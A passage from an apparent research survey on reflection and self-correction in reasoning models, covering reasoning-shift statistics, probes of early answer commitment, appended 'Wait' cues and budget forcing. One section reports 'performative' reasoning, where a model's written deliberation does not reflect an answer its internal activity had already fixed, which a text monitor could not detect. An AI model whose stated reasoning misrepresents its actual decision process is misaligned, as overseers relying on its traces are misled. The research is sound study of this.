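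| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 79.6% | −2.5 | 21.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.8% | −5.0 | 21.7% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 89.4% | −3.6 | 34.1% |
| Olympiad Bench | 80.2% | 78.4% | −1.8 | 19.1% |
| MATH | 97.4% | 96.0% | −1.4 | 37.6% |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much an error matters. Even on MATH, where accuracy fell least, the error rate rose by about half, from 2.6% to 4.0%. More cautious settings lowered accuracy by one point on average and used 12.0% fewer tokens, while the most aggressive setting lowered it by 8.1 points and used 40.7% fewer. The experiment doesn't show whether checking was the best use of those tokens, because it didn't test other methods with the same number of tokens.

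### Reflection in the training data

Models improve a lot after training on traces full of reflection, which is puzzling if most reflection only confirms an answer. Kang and colleagues investigated why by varying the amount of reflection in the training data.

The researchers began with traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B had written on mathematics problems. They kept only those that ended in the right answer and contained it as a candidate more than six times. They cut each trace at its first candidate, added the marker that ends the reasoning, and had the original model write out its final answer. They repeated this for the second through sixth candidates. They discarded the fewer than 0.5% of cases in which the final answer differed from the candidate at the cut.

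This produced six training sets for each source of traces. Traces cut at later candidates are longer, so the researchers reduced every set to 28 million tokens. As a result, the set cut at the first candidate covered 6,754 questions, while the one cut at the sixth covered only 3,405. They fine-tuned two ordinary chat models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set and split the resulting accuracy into the accuracy of the first answer and the gain from later reflection.

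The table shows how much better the two models did, on average, when trained on traces cut at the sixth candidate instead of the first.

| Source of training traces | Total gain (points) | From better first answers | From later reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +4.05 | +3.75 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +3.8 | +2.65 | +1.15 |

With Qwen3-8B's traces, the models trained on more reflection wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens after their first answer, which added 0.3 points of accuracy. They used about as many tokens as before to reach the first answer, but that answer was right more often. So reflection in the training data can make a model more accurate even if the reflection it then writes adds little. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, reflection after the first answer supplied a larger share of the gain, nearly a third.

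The researchers chose how much reflection each set contained, so the difference between the sets caused the gain. It is less clear which feature of the extra text mattered. Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace with more reflection shows several ways of solving the same problem. If so, a second solution written from scratch might have helped just as much, but they did not train on such solutions.

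The models also had little chance to learn to correct mistakes from these sets. Every trace gave the right answer wherever the researchers cut it, so almost all the added reflection must have confirmed an answer that was already right. To address this, Kang and colleagues found two traces by Qwen3-8B for each of about 6,000 problems, one with at least one correction and one in which every candidate answer was right. They built five training sets that used the corrective trace for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the problems.

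The share of corrective traces made no consistent difference. Llama's accuracy stayed between 25.6% and 27.3%, and Qwen's between 43.1% and 44.8%. The chance that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one ranged from 5.0% to 5.9% for Llama and from 3.6% to 4.6% for Qwen. With 100% corrective traces instead of none, it was slightly higher for Llama (5.3% against 5.0%) and slightly lower for Qwen (3.6% against 4.1%). These figures are for a single step, so a trace with several candidates has several chances to correct a wrong answer. Even so, imitating corrections did not make the models better at correcting themselves. One possible reason is that a corrective trace also contains a wrong answer, which the model learns to imitate along with the correction.

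Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after RL and found that it mainly improved their first answers. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 points and the gain from later reflection rose by 0.1. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. If RL affected R1-Zero in the same way, the growing number of reflective words in its traces is little help in explaining its accuracy. Unlike R1-Zero, however, both models had learned from long reasoning traces before RL began, so they may have had less left to learn about reflection.

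### Checks that come before the first answer

All these results concern what a model writes after it has reached an answer. Every model wrote more than half of its tokens before that point, and any checking in those tokens counts as part of the first try.

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and makes a slip in 40 of them. It corrects 30 of the slips before reaching its first answer, so 90 of its first answers are right. Later reflection corrects two more. Kang and colleagues' method would measure a gain of 2 percentage points from reflection, although without any checking the model would have got only 60 problems right.

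Real traces contain such early checks. In Nyandwi and colleagues' sample, the first self-correction came about a third of the way through a trace on average, which in most traces is probably before the first candidate answer. Lee and colleagues give a chemistry example in which a model puts the mass of a group of atoms at 31, writes "Wait", and recalculates it as 45 before working out its answer. The replacement steps in their traces were right more often than the originals, so corrections made before an answer seem to improve the steps it depends on. No one has yet measured how much accuracy would fall if a model lost only these early corrections.

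In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found a contrast between checks during the work and checks after it. They sorted the steps in reasoning traces into 17 categories, four of them kinds of reflection. Self-monitoring, in which the model looks back for errors, was by far the most common of the four. Working out why an attempt failed was much rarer, and the software that labelled most of the steps recognised it less reliably.

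In one of the rarer cases, DeepSeek-R1 detected an error while it was still solving a geometry problem. Its coordinates gave a whole triangle an area of 81, but the problem gave part of that triangle an area of 288. The model identified that it had taken the coordinates from code meant only to draw the figure, and started again.

Checking after an answer helped much less. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers this way, and all five corrections were to the formatting. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little that could have exposed a mistake.

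Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after that answer and used instructions and examples to prompt the model to find the cause of the failure, consider what it might have done differently and adjust its strategy. The model reached the right answer in 43 cases, or 69%.

This shows that the models could solve most of these problems, but not that the guided reflection helped. Trying again without it would also have corrected some wrong answers, and the study reports no such comparison. All 62 answers were wrong to begin with, so the experiment also can't show how many right answers the same instructions would have made wrong.

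Self-monitoring may not be weak in every model. In MiniMax-M2, a newer reasoning model that Chen and colleagues also examined, traces with a larger share of self-monitoring were more often right. This is a correlation between traces and may be confounded, but it is a reason not to assume that results from 2025 models hold for their successors.

### Whether the model has already settled its answer

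A model's answer may also be fixed before the model writes it down. If so, even some of the reflection before the first candidate answer would come too late to change it. Researchers look for this with probes, which are small programs trained to predict something, such as the model's final answer, from the model's internal activity.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished trace: a probe, forced answering and a monitor. In forced answering, the researchers cut the trace off and made the model choose at once. The monitor was a separate language model that read the text so far and judged which answer, if any, the text favoured. The researchers applied all three methods to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss 120B on four-option multiple-choice questions.

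On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the probe and forced answering could often predict the final answer from the start, well before the monitor could find it in the text. In one trace, the probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term in the question, and went through all four options three times without changing the probe's prediction. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, early predictions were much less accurate and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. The gap between the probe and the monitor was also smaller, so the model's text matched its internal answer more closely.

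Stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux once the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Much of what the model would have written after that point therefore made little difference to its score.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, object that a probe may detect something other than a decision. Just before a model writes a candidate answer, its internal activity must contain whatever produces those words. If that candidate happens to be the final answer, the probe will appear to have detected a decision.

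To separate the two, the researchers used logic puzzles and selected traces in which the model named a wrong candidate but later reached the right answer. They used one probe to predict the name about to appear and another to predict the final answer, both at the point just before the model first named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing, and the second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B.

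When Han and colleagues used conditions closer to those of *Reasoning Theater*, however, the order reversed. In Qwen3-8B's reasoning on MMLU questions, a probe for the final answer beat the best constant guess by 62.8 points, while a probe for the next option to be named beat it by only 23.0. Before the model had named any option, the final answer could already be predicted 40.2 points better than by a constant guess. So their objection doesn't explain away the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on this kind of question. The two experiments differed in model, task and type of probe, and an attempt to find out which difference mattered failed because some of the probes did not train properly.

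The type of task probably matters a great deal. A model may recall the answer to a knowledge question at once, but it has to count before it can give the result of a count. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) includes tasks that a model has to work through step by step, such as deciding whether a count of digits is odd or even. In these tasks, the exact answer could be read from the model's activity only about one step before the reasoning ended. Earlier activity held vague hints, which were less accurate than the answers the model gave when asked to answer without reasoning.

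Reading an answer early also doesn't prove that the early signal determines what the model will do. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the choice of whether to call an outside tool. In some cases, a probe could predict the choice before the model wrote any reasoning. When the researchers shifted the model's activity along the direction the probe had found, the choice flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new choice instead of resisting it. The early signal did affect the model's behaviour here, but choosing whether to call a tool is a different task from finding a right answer.

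In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used forced answers to find when a model's answer stops changing. They cut traces from three reasoning models after every sentence and recorded the model's answer and confidence at each point. They kept only traces in which reasoning had clearly helped. Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In GPT-oss 20B on MATH questions, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma 4 and after 43% to 68% in GPT-oss 20B.

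After the boundary, the models often kept hedging and rechecking, but their forced answers hardly changed. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that late reflection mostly confirms an earlier answer. The stability is partly a result of the method, because a trace whose answer changed late would tend to have a late boundary. How early the boundary came is therefore more informative than how little the answers changed after it.

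Models did change their answers before the boundary. In many traces, the forced answers included one or more confident wrong guesses that the model later abandoned. In GPT-oss 20B on MATH questions, traces with such guesses averaged 688 tokens, against 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. The revisions that mattered therefore came before the double-checking at the end, and some of the abandoned guesses may never have appeared in the text as candidate answers.

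Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in GPT-oss 20B's traces on the 2025 AIME. Changing 20% of the numbers before the boundary, with the later text removed, left the final answer the same in 61% of cases. Changing 20% of those after it, with the earlier text intact, left the answer the same in 95%. Changing half of the numbers lowered these figures to 27% and 72%. The late text therefore has some effect, since changing half of its numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers. But the comparison favours higher figures for the late text, because the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning.

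Probes also suggest what triggers reflection. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The First Impression Problem* that a model forms a guess as soon as it reads a question, and reflects excessively when its reasoning then conflicts with that guess. Boppana and colleagues' results are consistent with a link between reflection and uncertainty. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, changes of course such as backtracking made up 2.0% of steps when the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. Boppana and colleagues say such steps occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but this is too strong because the rate only roughly doubles. Harder questions could also cause both the low confidence and the changes of course.

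The probe's prediction should tend to shift just after written doubt appears if the doubt changes the answer, and before it if the doubt only follows a change already made. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift in the prediction as at other times, but this wasn't true on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-oss 120B, the doubt seemed to come first. The results also varied substantially with how large a shift had to be to count and how many steps ahead the researchers looked, so they don't establish which comes first.

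## Spontaneous changes of course and changes prompted from outside

Where doubt appears in a trace can't show whether doubt improves the answer. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, counted the changes of course that models made unprompted during RL, then prompted the models to reconsider. Unprompted changes were usually associated with lower accuracy, but the prompt made a small model more accurate at mathematics.

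They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, separately on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a car. They ran twenty checkpoints per task on every test question, eight times at each of four temperatures, which gave 723,200 traces. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B produced another 320,000, on mathematics only. The training achieved much less than R1-Zero's did, raising the small model's accuracy on MATH questions only from 31% to 35%.

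### Reasoning shifts and "Aha" events

A trace contains a reasoning shift if the model writes a phrase such as "wait" or "this fails because" and then substantially changes its plan, such as by rejecting a hypothesis or switching method. Software searched for the phrases, and GPT-4o then judged whether a real revision followed, reading at most the first 4,096 characters of the trace. On 20 traces, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human labellers 90% of the time, although pairs of labellers agreed with each other only 70% of the time. The labellers' instructions excluded small arithmetic fixes.

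Shifts occurred in 6.3% of all traces, and not all were strictly spontaneous. The mathematics prompt included an instruction to repeat the steps if the model spotted an error, and the crossword prompt included one to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check failed. The crossword prompt also contained a worked solution, including a failed first attempt, to a clue that appeared in the test, "Shoe liner at home on fish" (INSOLE). In one trace that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro present as an "Aha" moment, the model solves this clue by repeating the prompt's solution almost word for word.

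An "Aha" event is defined more strictly, for a question and a checkpoint instead of a single trace. The model must have nearly always failed the question and rarely shifted on it at all earlier checkpoints. At the current checkpoint, traces with a shift must be more accurate than traces overall. In a conference poster, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report that 0.45% to 2.80% of the small model's question-checkpoint pairs meet these criteria at the highest temperature, depending on the thresholds.

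This rarity is weak evidence about the value of reflection, because the definition excludes any question the model could already solve more than occasionally. Some of the events may also be coincidences. In each of the five mathematics examples that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro publish, only one of eight traces contained a shift, and that trace was also the only one marked right. If shifts and right answers were unrelated, they would still occur in the same trace in one such case out of eight. Two of the five answers marked right are actually wrong. The model gave −1/27 where the answer is 27, and −1/8 where it is 1/8, so the scoring software may have accepted any answer that contained the right one.

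### Why the pooled comparison misleads

The small model's traces were right 2.57% of the time when they contained a shift and 16.44% of the time when they didn't. But about 83% of the traces with a shift came from Rush Hour, compared with 41% of the others, and the model almost never solved Rush Hour. Even if shifts had made no difference to accuracy within any task, the traces with a shift would have been right only about 5% of the time.

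| Task | Traces with a shift | Right with a shift | Right without | Difference (points) | Same-question difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% | +10.5 | +3.3 |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last column comes from a regression that gives each question its own baseline and adjusts for temperature. In mathematics, this removes more than half of the difference, so harder questions account for much of it. The crossword estimate is small enough that it could be due to chance. For the larger models on mathematics, the same-question differences were −8.3 points (Qwen) and −5.3 points (Llama).

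The remaining eight points or so may still reflect confounding by indication. A shift counts only if the model rejects part of its own work, which it usually does when the attempt is going badly. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, looked at traces in which four reasoning models had abandoned a wrong approach and reached the right answer. In 65% to 78% of them, the correction followed an explicit error, such as a contradiction or a failed check. In the rest, the model began to doubt its work without any visible error.

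The length limit could also have made shifts look worse. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro capped mathematics answers at 750 tokens, so a model that changed method halfway through had few tokens left to finish. R1-Zero had a far higher limit and could have completed the second method.

Nyandwi and colleagues compared responses to the same question and found that self-correction was associated with higher accuracy, but they tested a stronger model and counted any explicit revision as self-correction. Reasoning shifts are closer to the abandoned attempts that Feng and colleagues measured, which are also associated with wrong answers.

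d'Aliberti and Ribeiro repeated the pooled analysis on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. Their main text puts R1's shift rate on mathematics at 0.00% to 0.25%, but the table it cites gives 4.70% to 5.17%. The higher figures are probably correct, because the table also lists the counts (188 to 207 shifts in 4,000 traces) and the appendix repeats the percentages. R1 was right in about 20% of traces with a shift and 54% of the others.

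Question difficulty could explain that gap, since there is no same-question estimate for R1. The 54% is suspiciously low, given that the eight reasoning models Kang and colleagues tested averaged 94.7% on MATH questions. The 750-token limit probably lowered R1's accuracy a lot, so this is a poor test of reflection in a model trained to reason at length.

### A second attempt with a cue to reconsider

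In the intervention, the model answered each question and then answered it again with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." All other settings stayed the same. The small model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Confounding by indication can't explain the gain, because the cue was added to every question regardless of how the first attempt went.

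The second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers right and 23,500 right answers wrong. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro take this imbalance as a sign that the effect is "not merely random flipping". However, the model had started with about 217,000 wrong answers and only 103,000 right ones. It therefore fixed 23.3% of the wrong answers and broke 22.8% of the right ones. The formula for fix and break rates gives

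0.678 × 23.3 − 0.322 × 22.8 = 15.8 − 7.3 = 8.5 points,

close to the reported gain of 8.4. Since the two rates are almost equal, the gain came from there being more wrong answers to change. The model was no better at changing wrong answers than at changing right ones.

If a model's fix rate for wrong answers equaled its break rate for right ones, reconsidering would lower its accuracy whenever it started above the break-even point of 50%. For example, a hypothetical model with 66% accuracy and both rates at 23% would fix 7.8 of the 34 wrong answers in every 100 and break 15.2 of the 66 right ones, so its accuracy would fall by 7.4 points.

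The appendix gives results for the two larger models on part of the mathematics data. Their fix and break rates, calculated from the published counts, were far from equal.

| Model and task | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23.3% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 61.1% | 33.9% | 16.8% |
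| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 40.0% | 21.8% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 7.2% | 62.0% |

The larger Qwen model corrected wrong answers at twice the rate it changed right ones to wrong, so its accuracy rose even though it was already right more than half the time. Llama did roughly the reverse, and its accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The crossword result is an extreme case of the same arithmetic. The model lost most of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose slightly because it had very few right answers to begin with.

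d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report no second attempt without the cue. A plain repeat of the first attempt would on average be exactly as accurate as the first, with equal numbers of fixed and broken answers. The crossword counts, 5,380 fixed and 5,004 broken, are close to that pattern. The mathematics counts are not, so something about the second attempt must have made it better.

The cue is one possible explanation. Another is the first attempt itself, if the model could still read it, but the published description doesn't make clear whether it could. If so, the model could have finished a solution that had hit the token limit, or restated an answer that the scoring software had failed to read. A control that kept the first attempt in view and replaced the cue with neutral words would help separate these explanations.

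The second attempts also help test whether unprompted shifts cause errors. At temperature zero, Qwen2.5-7B's first attempts were 45 points less accurate when they contained a shift. When the model answered the same questions again, the gap between those two groups of questions was still 41 points. If it started afresh, a shift in the first attempt can't have made the second less accurate, so most of the gap must come from differences between the questions.

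### Whether reconsidering helps more when the model is uncertain

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher the more evenly a model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

The entropy H of the next-token prediction is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and 1.39 when four are. The researchers averaged H over each first attempt and classed the top fifth in each task as high-entropy. This average only partly tracks uncertainty about the answer, because a model can be unsure whether to write "so" or "thus", or be certain of every token in a false equation.

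Unprompted shifts were not clearly helpful even at high entropy. In mathematics, traces with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than those without one in the high-entropy group, and 22.9 points less accurate in the rest. Shifts were also rarer in high-entropy mathematics traces, which fits poorly with d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's conclusion that shifts are symptoms of unstable inference. However, a model can run into a contradiction without becoming unsure of its next word, so low entropy does not rule out unstable inference.

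The cue brought larger gains at high entropy. In a somewhat larger set of mathematics traces, accuracy rose from 19.7% to 35.1% in the high-entropy group and from 35.9% to 41.8% in the rest, gains of 15.4 and 5.8 points. But the high-entropy group started with a larger share of wrong answers to fix. If the cue corrected 23% of wrong answers and made 23% of right answers wrong in both groups, the formula would predict gains of 13.9 and 6.5 points. Lower starting accuracy can therefore explain most of the difference.

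Consistent with this, a regression that adjusted for the question and for whether the first answer was right found no clear link between entropy and the accuracy of the small model's second attempt at mathematics. In Llama, higher entropy went with slightly lower accuracy on the second attempt. But a much smaller test, with three differently worded cues, found a strong link: an increase of one standard deviation in entropy was associated with 2.2 to 2.5 times the odds of a right second answer. That test used only the final checkpoint and a single low temperature, which may or may not explain the conflict.

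Entropy may still be useful for deciding when to ask for a second attempt, because high-entropy answers are more likely to be wrong. It could be useful for this even if the model is no better at reconsidering when it is uncertain.

### The effect of a single expression of doubt

Kim and colleagues ran the control that was missing from the two-attempt experiment. They collected wrong traces from two Qwen3 base models on mathematics questions and cut each trace 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through. The model continued four times, either directly or after an inserted phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" With a phrase, the model reached the right answer in about 15% of cases. It recovered less often after later cuts. Recovery fell fastest without a phrase and was close to zero at the 90% cut. Inserting a phrase that expressed doubt therefore helped more than restarting from the same point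 without one.

Interrupting the model also made it write more. Near the end of a trace, an uninterrupted model may just state its answer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of doubt from the effect of extra computation. And because every trace was wrong, the experiment can't measure the break rate, which is how often correct answers become wrong. The break rate matters because unprompted doubts are often misplaced. When reasoning models questioned their work without a visible error, the trace was wrong in only 24.4% of cases, averaged over the four models.

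Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, estimated the effect of doubts that models had raised themselves. They tested eight reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, with up to 14 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond. From the models' traces they took about 13,400 places where one of nine words appeared, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". At each place, the model continued eight times after the word, and eight times from just before it with all nine words forbidden. The estimated effect is

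share right after the word − share right with the words forbidden.

If five of eight continuations are correct with "wait" added and three of eight are correct without it, the effect is 25 percentage points. Both sets start from the same unfinished trace, so neither question difficulty nor confounding by indication can explain the difference.

Even the smallest models expressed doubt often, but the benefit of doing so grew substantially with model size. Small models seem to lack the ability to use doubt more than the tendency to express it. The benefit was greatest where the model was uncertain and could still reach the right answer. Lee and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the final answers, so a state is uncertain if continuations from it end in many different answers. The link between uncertainty and benefit is partly unavoidable, because a word can't change much where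 nearly every continuation already gives the same answer.

The comparison also measures more than the effect of a single word, because the ban lasted for the whole continuation. It removed all the model's later doubts, along with ordinary uses of "might" and "check". Forcing a model to avoid common words could itself lower accuracy. Continuations with doubt may also have been longer. The comparison included only questions that a model solved in 25% to 75% of its attempts, which leaves out easy questions, where doubt could turn the most right answers into wrong ones.

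Lee and colleagues also inserted text into wrong traces at points from which none of the model's own continuations had succeeded. Expressions of doubt helped modestly, hints taken from other questions helped little, and relevant hints helped much more. These results support their view that reflection mainly makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already reach. The lack of a successful continuation is only a rough sign that an answer was out of reach, however. In a check on Qwen3-4B, 28 of 76 points with no success in eight continuations had at least one success in 64.

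### Unprompted revisions in newer models

*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recent models on rebus puzzles, which are pictures that encode a word or phrase. It compared the first and last answers within each trace, where both were available. All eleven models were more accurate in their last answers. Qwen 3.8 Max went from 50.0% to 58.4%, fixing 22.8% of its wrong first answers and breaking 5.9% of its correct ones. Kimi K3 went from 52.5% to 55.3%, fixing 11.8% and breaking 5.3%.

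These models rarely abandoned a right answer once they had named it. No model's break rate exceeded 11.1%, well below the rates for prompted second attempts in the table above. However, the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, and a first answer to a rebus may be only a tentative reading of the picture.

Noticing a problem often didn't lead to a better answer. When a model explicitly noted a conflict between a candidate answer and the clues, no effective revision followed in 33% to 67% of traces, depending on the model. Guo and colleagues also had models continue from such a conflict with or without their earlier reasoning. Without that reasoning, models were significantly less likely to keep a wrong candidate but only modestly more likely to find the right answer.

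## Making a model think longer by appending "Wait"

Kim and colleagues inserted doubts into traces they knew were wrong. Someone using a model doesn't know which traces are wrong, so a practical method has to treat them all alike. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) introduced budget forcing, which stops a model from ending its trace and appends the word "Wait".

### How budget forcing works

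The researchers first needed a model that wrote long reasoning traces. From about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, they selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted, each with a trace written by a Google Gemini model. Only 53.6% of the traces reached the right answer. The researchers accepted this because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the traces, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors, and called the result s1-32B.

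When such a model finishes its trace, it writes a special marker and then its final answer. To shorten a trace, software inserts the marker at a length limit, and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has written so far. To lengthen a trace, the software blocks the marker when the model is about to write it and appends "Wait" instead. The model then continues the trace, and the software can repeat the step the next time the model is about to stop.

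In one example, s1-32B counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and is about to stop. After the appended "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

With budget forcing, s1-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 questions. The gain levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because in Kang and colleagues' tests Qwen3-8B, a model a quarter of the size, scored 82.1% on the same questions without any forcing.

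Every trace had "Wait" appended, so confounding by indication can't explain the gain, but chance could. If only two answers had changed, and each was equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong, both would have become right a quarter of the time.

Muennighoff and colleagues also blocked the marker twice with different words, or with no word at all.

| What the software appended | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA-Diamond |
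|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the model could stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing, but the model had to continue | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

"Wait" beat "Hmm" by one AIME question and tied with it on the other two sets. The second row is more informative, because it shows that the model got 14 fewer MATH questions and 5 fewer science questions right when it had to continue without an appended word than when it could stop. Extra length alone therefore didn't help here, and the appended word affected how useful the continuation was. On MATH, though, "Wait" was no better than letting the model stop.

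The same study also shows why observed trace length is a poor guide to the effect of thinking longer. The researchers sampled traces from s1-32B until one was shorter than a chosen limit, and repeated this for limits between 3,500 and 16,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as the limit rose. On one question, the model went straight to the right approach under a 4,000-token limit but backtracked a lot under an 8,000-token limit. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that traces tend to be short when the model is on the right track from the start, and long when it has made mistakes. Naturally long traces were less accurate, even though forcing the same model to produce longer traces made it slightly more accurate. Confounding by indication would produce this pattern.

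### Curves that come from cutting traces short

Muennighoff and colleagues plotted accuracy against the average number of thinking tokens and got a rising curve. Only the last three points on the detailed AIME curve came from appending "Wait", and the rest came from cutting the model's thinking short. Many readers took the rising curve as evidence that more thinking makes a model more accurate, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) still cites budget forcing as an early sign that extra computation after training helps.

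Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that truncation accounts for most of the rise in accuracy with longer thinking. Wu cut off four models' responses to 2024 AIME problems at various lengths and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy rose with the length limit in all four, including two chat models not trained on long reasoning traces. One of these, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, solved few problems even at full length, but its curve had the same shape.

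A model that never reflects would produce such a curve too. Suppose it can solve four problems, which take it 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 1,000 tokens it solves one, and each doubling of the limit lets it finish one more, so its accuracy rises from 25% to 100%. The curve shows that the model needs enough tokens to finish its solutions, but not whether continuing after it has finished would make it more accurate.

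How researchers score unfinished responses can also change the curve. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) scored Qwen3.5-4B in two ways. The first counted a response that hit the limit as wrong, while the second used software to end the trace at the limit and give the model a short space to answer.

| Approximate limit (tokens) | AIME, unfinished is wrong | AIME, answer forced | GPQA-Diamond, unfinished is wrong | GPQA-Diamond, answer forced |
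|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.6% | 9.4% | 4.0% | 60.3% |
| 8,000 | 5.6% | 21.7% | 31.3% | 66.8% |
| 16,000 | 34.4% | 45.6% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| 32,000 | 65.0% | 69.4% | 78.1% | 77.3% |

On the science questions, raising the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens appears to improve accuracy by 74 points, but the gain is only 17 points when the model is forced to answer at the limit. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from giving the model enough room to state an answer. On the AIME, the gain is still 60 points when an answer is forced, so the model needed most of its reasoning to solve the problems. But that reasoning includes the first derivation as well as any checks, and comparing token limits doesn't separate them. Kang and colleagues come closer to separating them by cutting each trace at its first candidate answer.

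Even when accuracy rises with each appended "Wait", the gain can come from reduced truncation. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model between 1 and 16 thinking steps of 256 tokens each, with "Wait" between them. After SFT on 525 long traces, the model gained more from each extra step than it had before, which suggests that it had learned to use the word. But with a single step, 75% of its responses hit the token limit. A version with further RL training beat the SFT model at every number of steps, but the SFT model did about as well as that version when it could write up to 32,000 tokens without dividing the trace into steps. Much of the SFT model's gain from extra steps therefore probably came from having enough tokens to finish its responses.

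### Appending "Wait" again and again

Wu also separately tested the part of budget forcing that makes the model think longer. In s1-32B's published outputs, the model solved one problem after the first "Wait". After the second, it solved a different problem but got the first one wrong again. Accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem.

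For four other models, Wu sent the finished response back with "Wait" added at the end, which is closer to asking a model to review its answer than to preventing it from ending its reasoning. The table gives averages over three runs on the 30 AIME questions, or two runs for DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Before | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
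| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| Qwen-32B trained on R1's traces | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

The largest gain, from 15.6% to 18.9%, is three more right answers in 90 attempts. The models often opened with a phrase such as "Let's re-check this" and then repeated the same solution. After the second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 86.7% of the time. In Tsui's tests, "Wait" had raised this model's accuracy by more than 30 points, but those tests used planted errors, probably in problems the model could usually solve.

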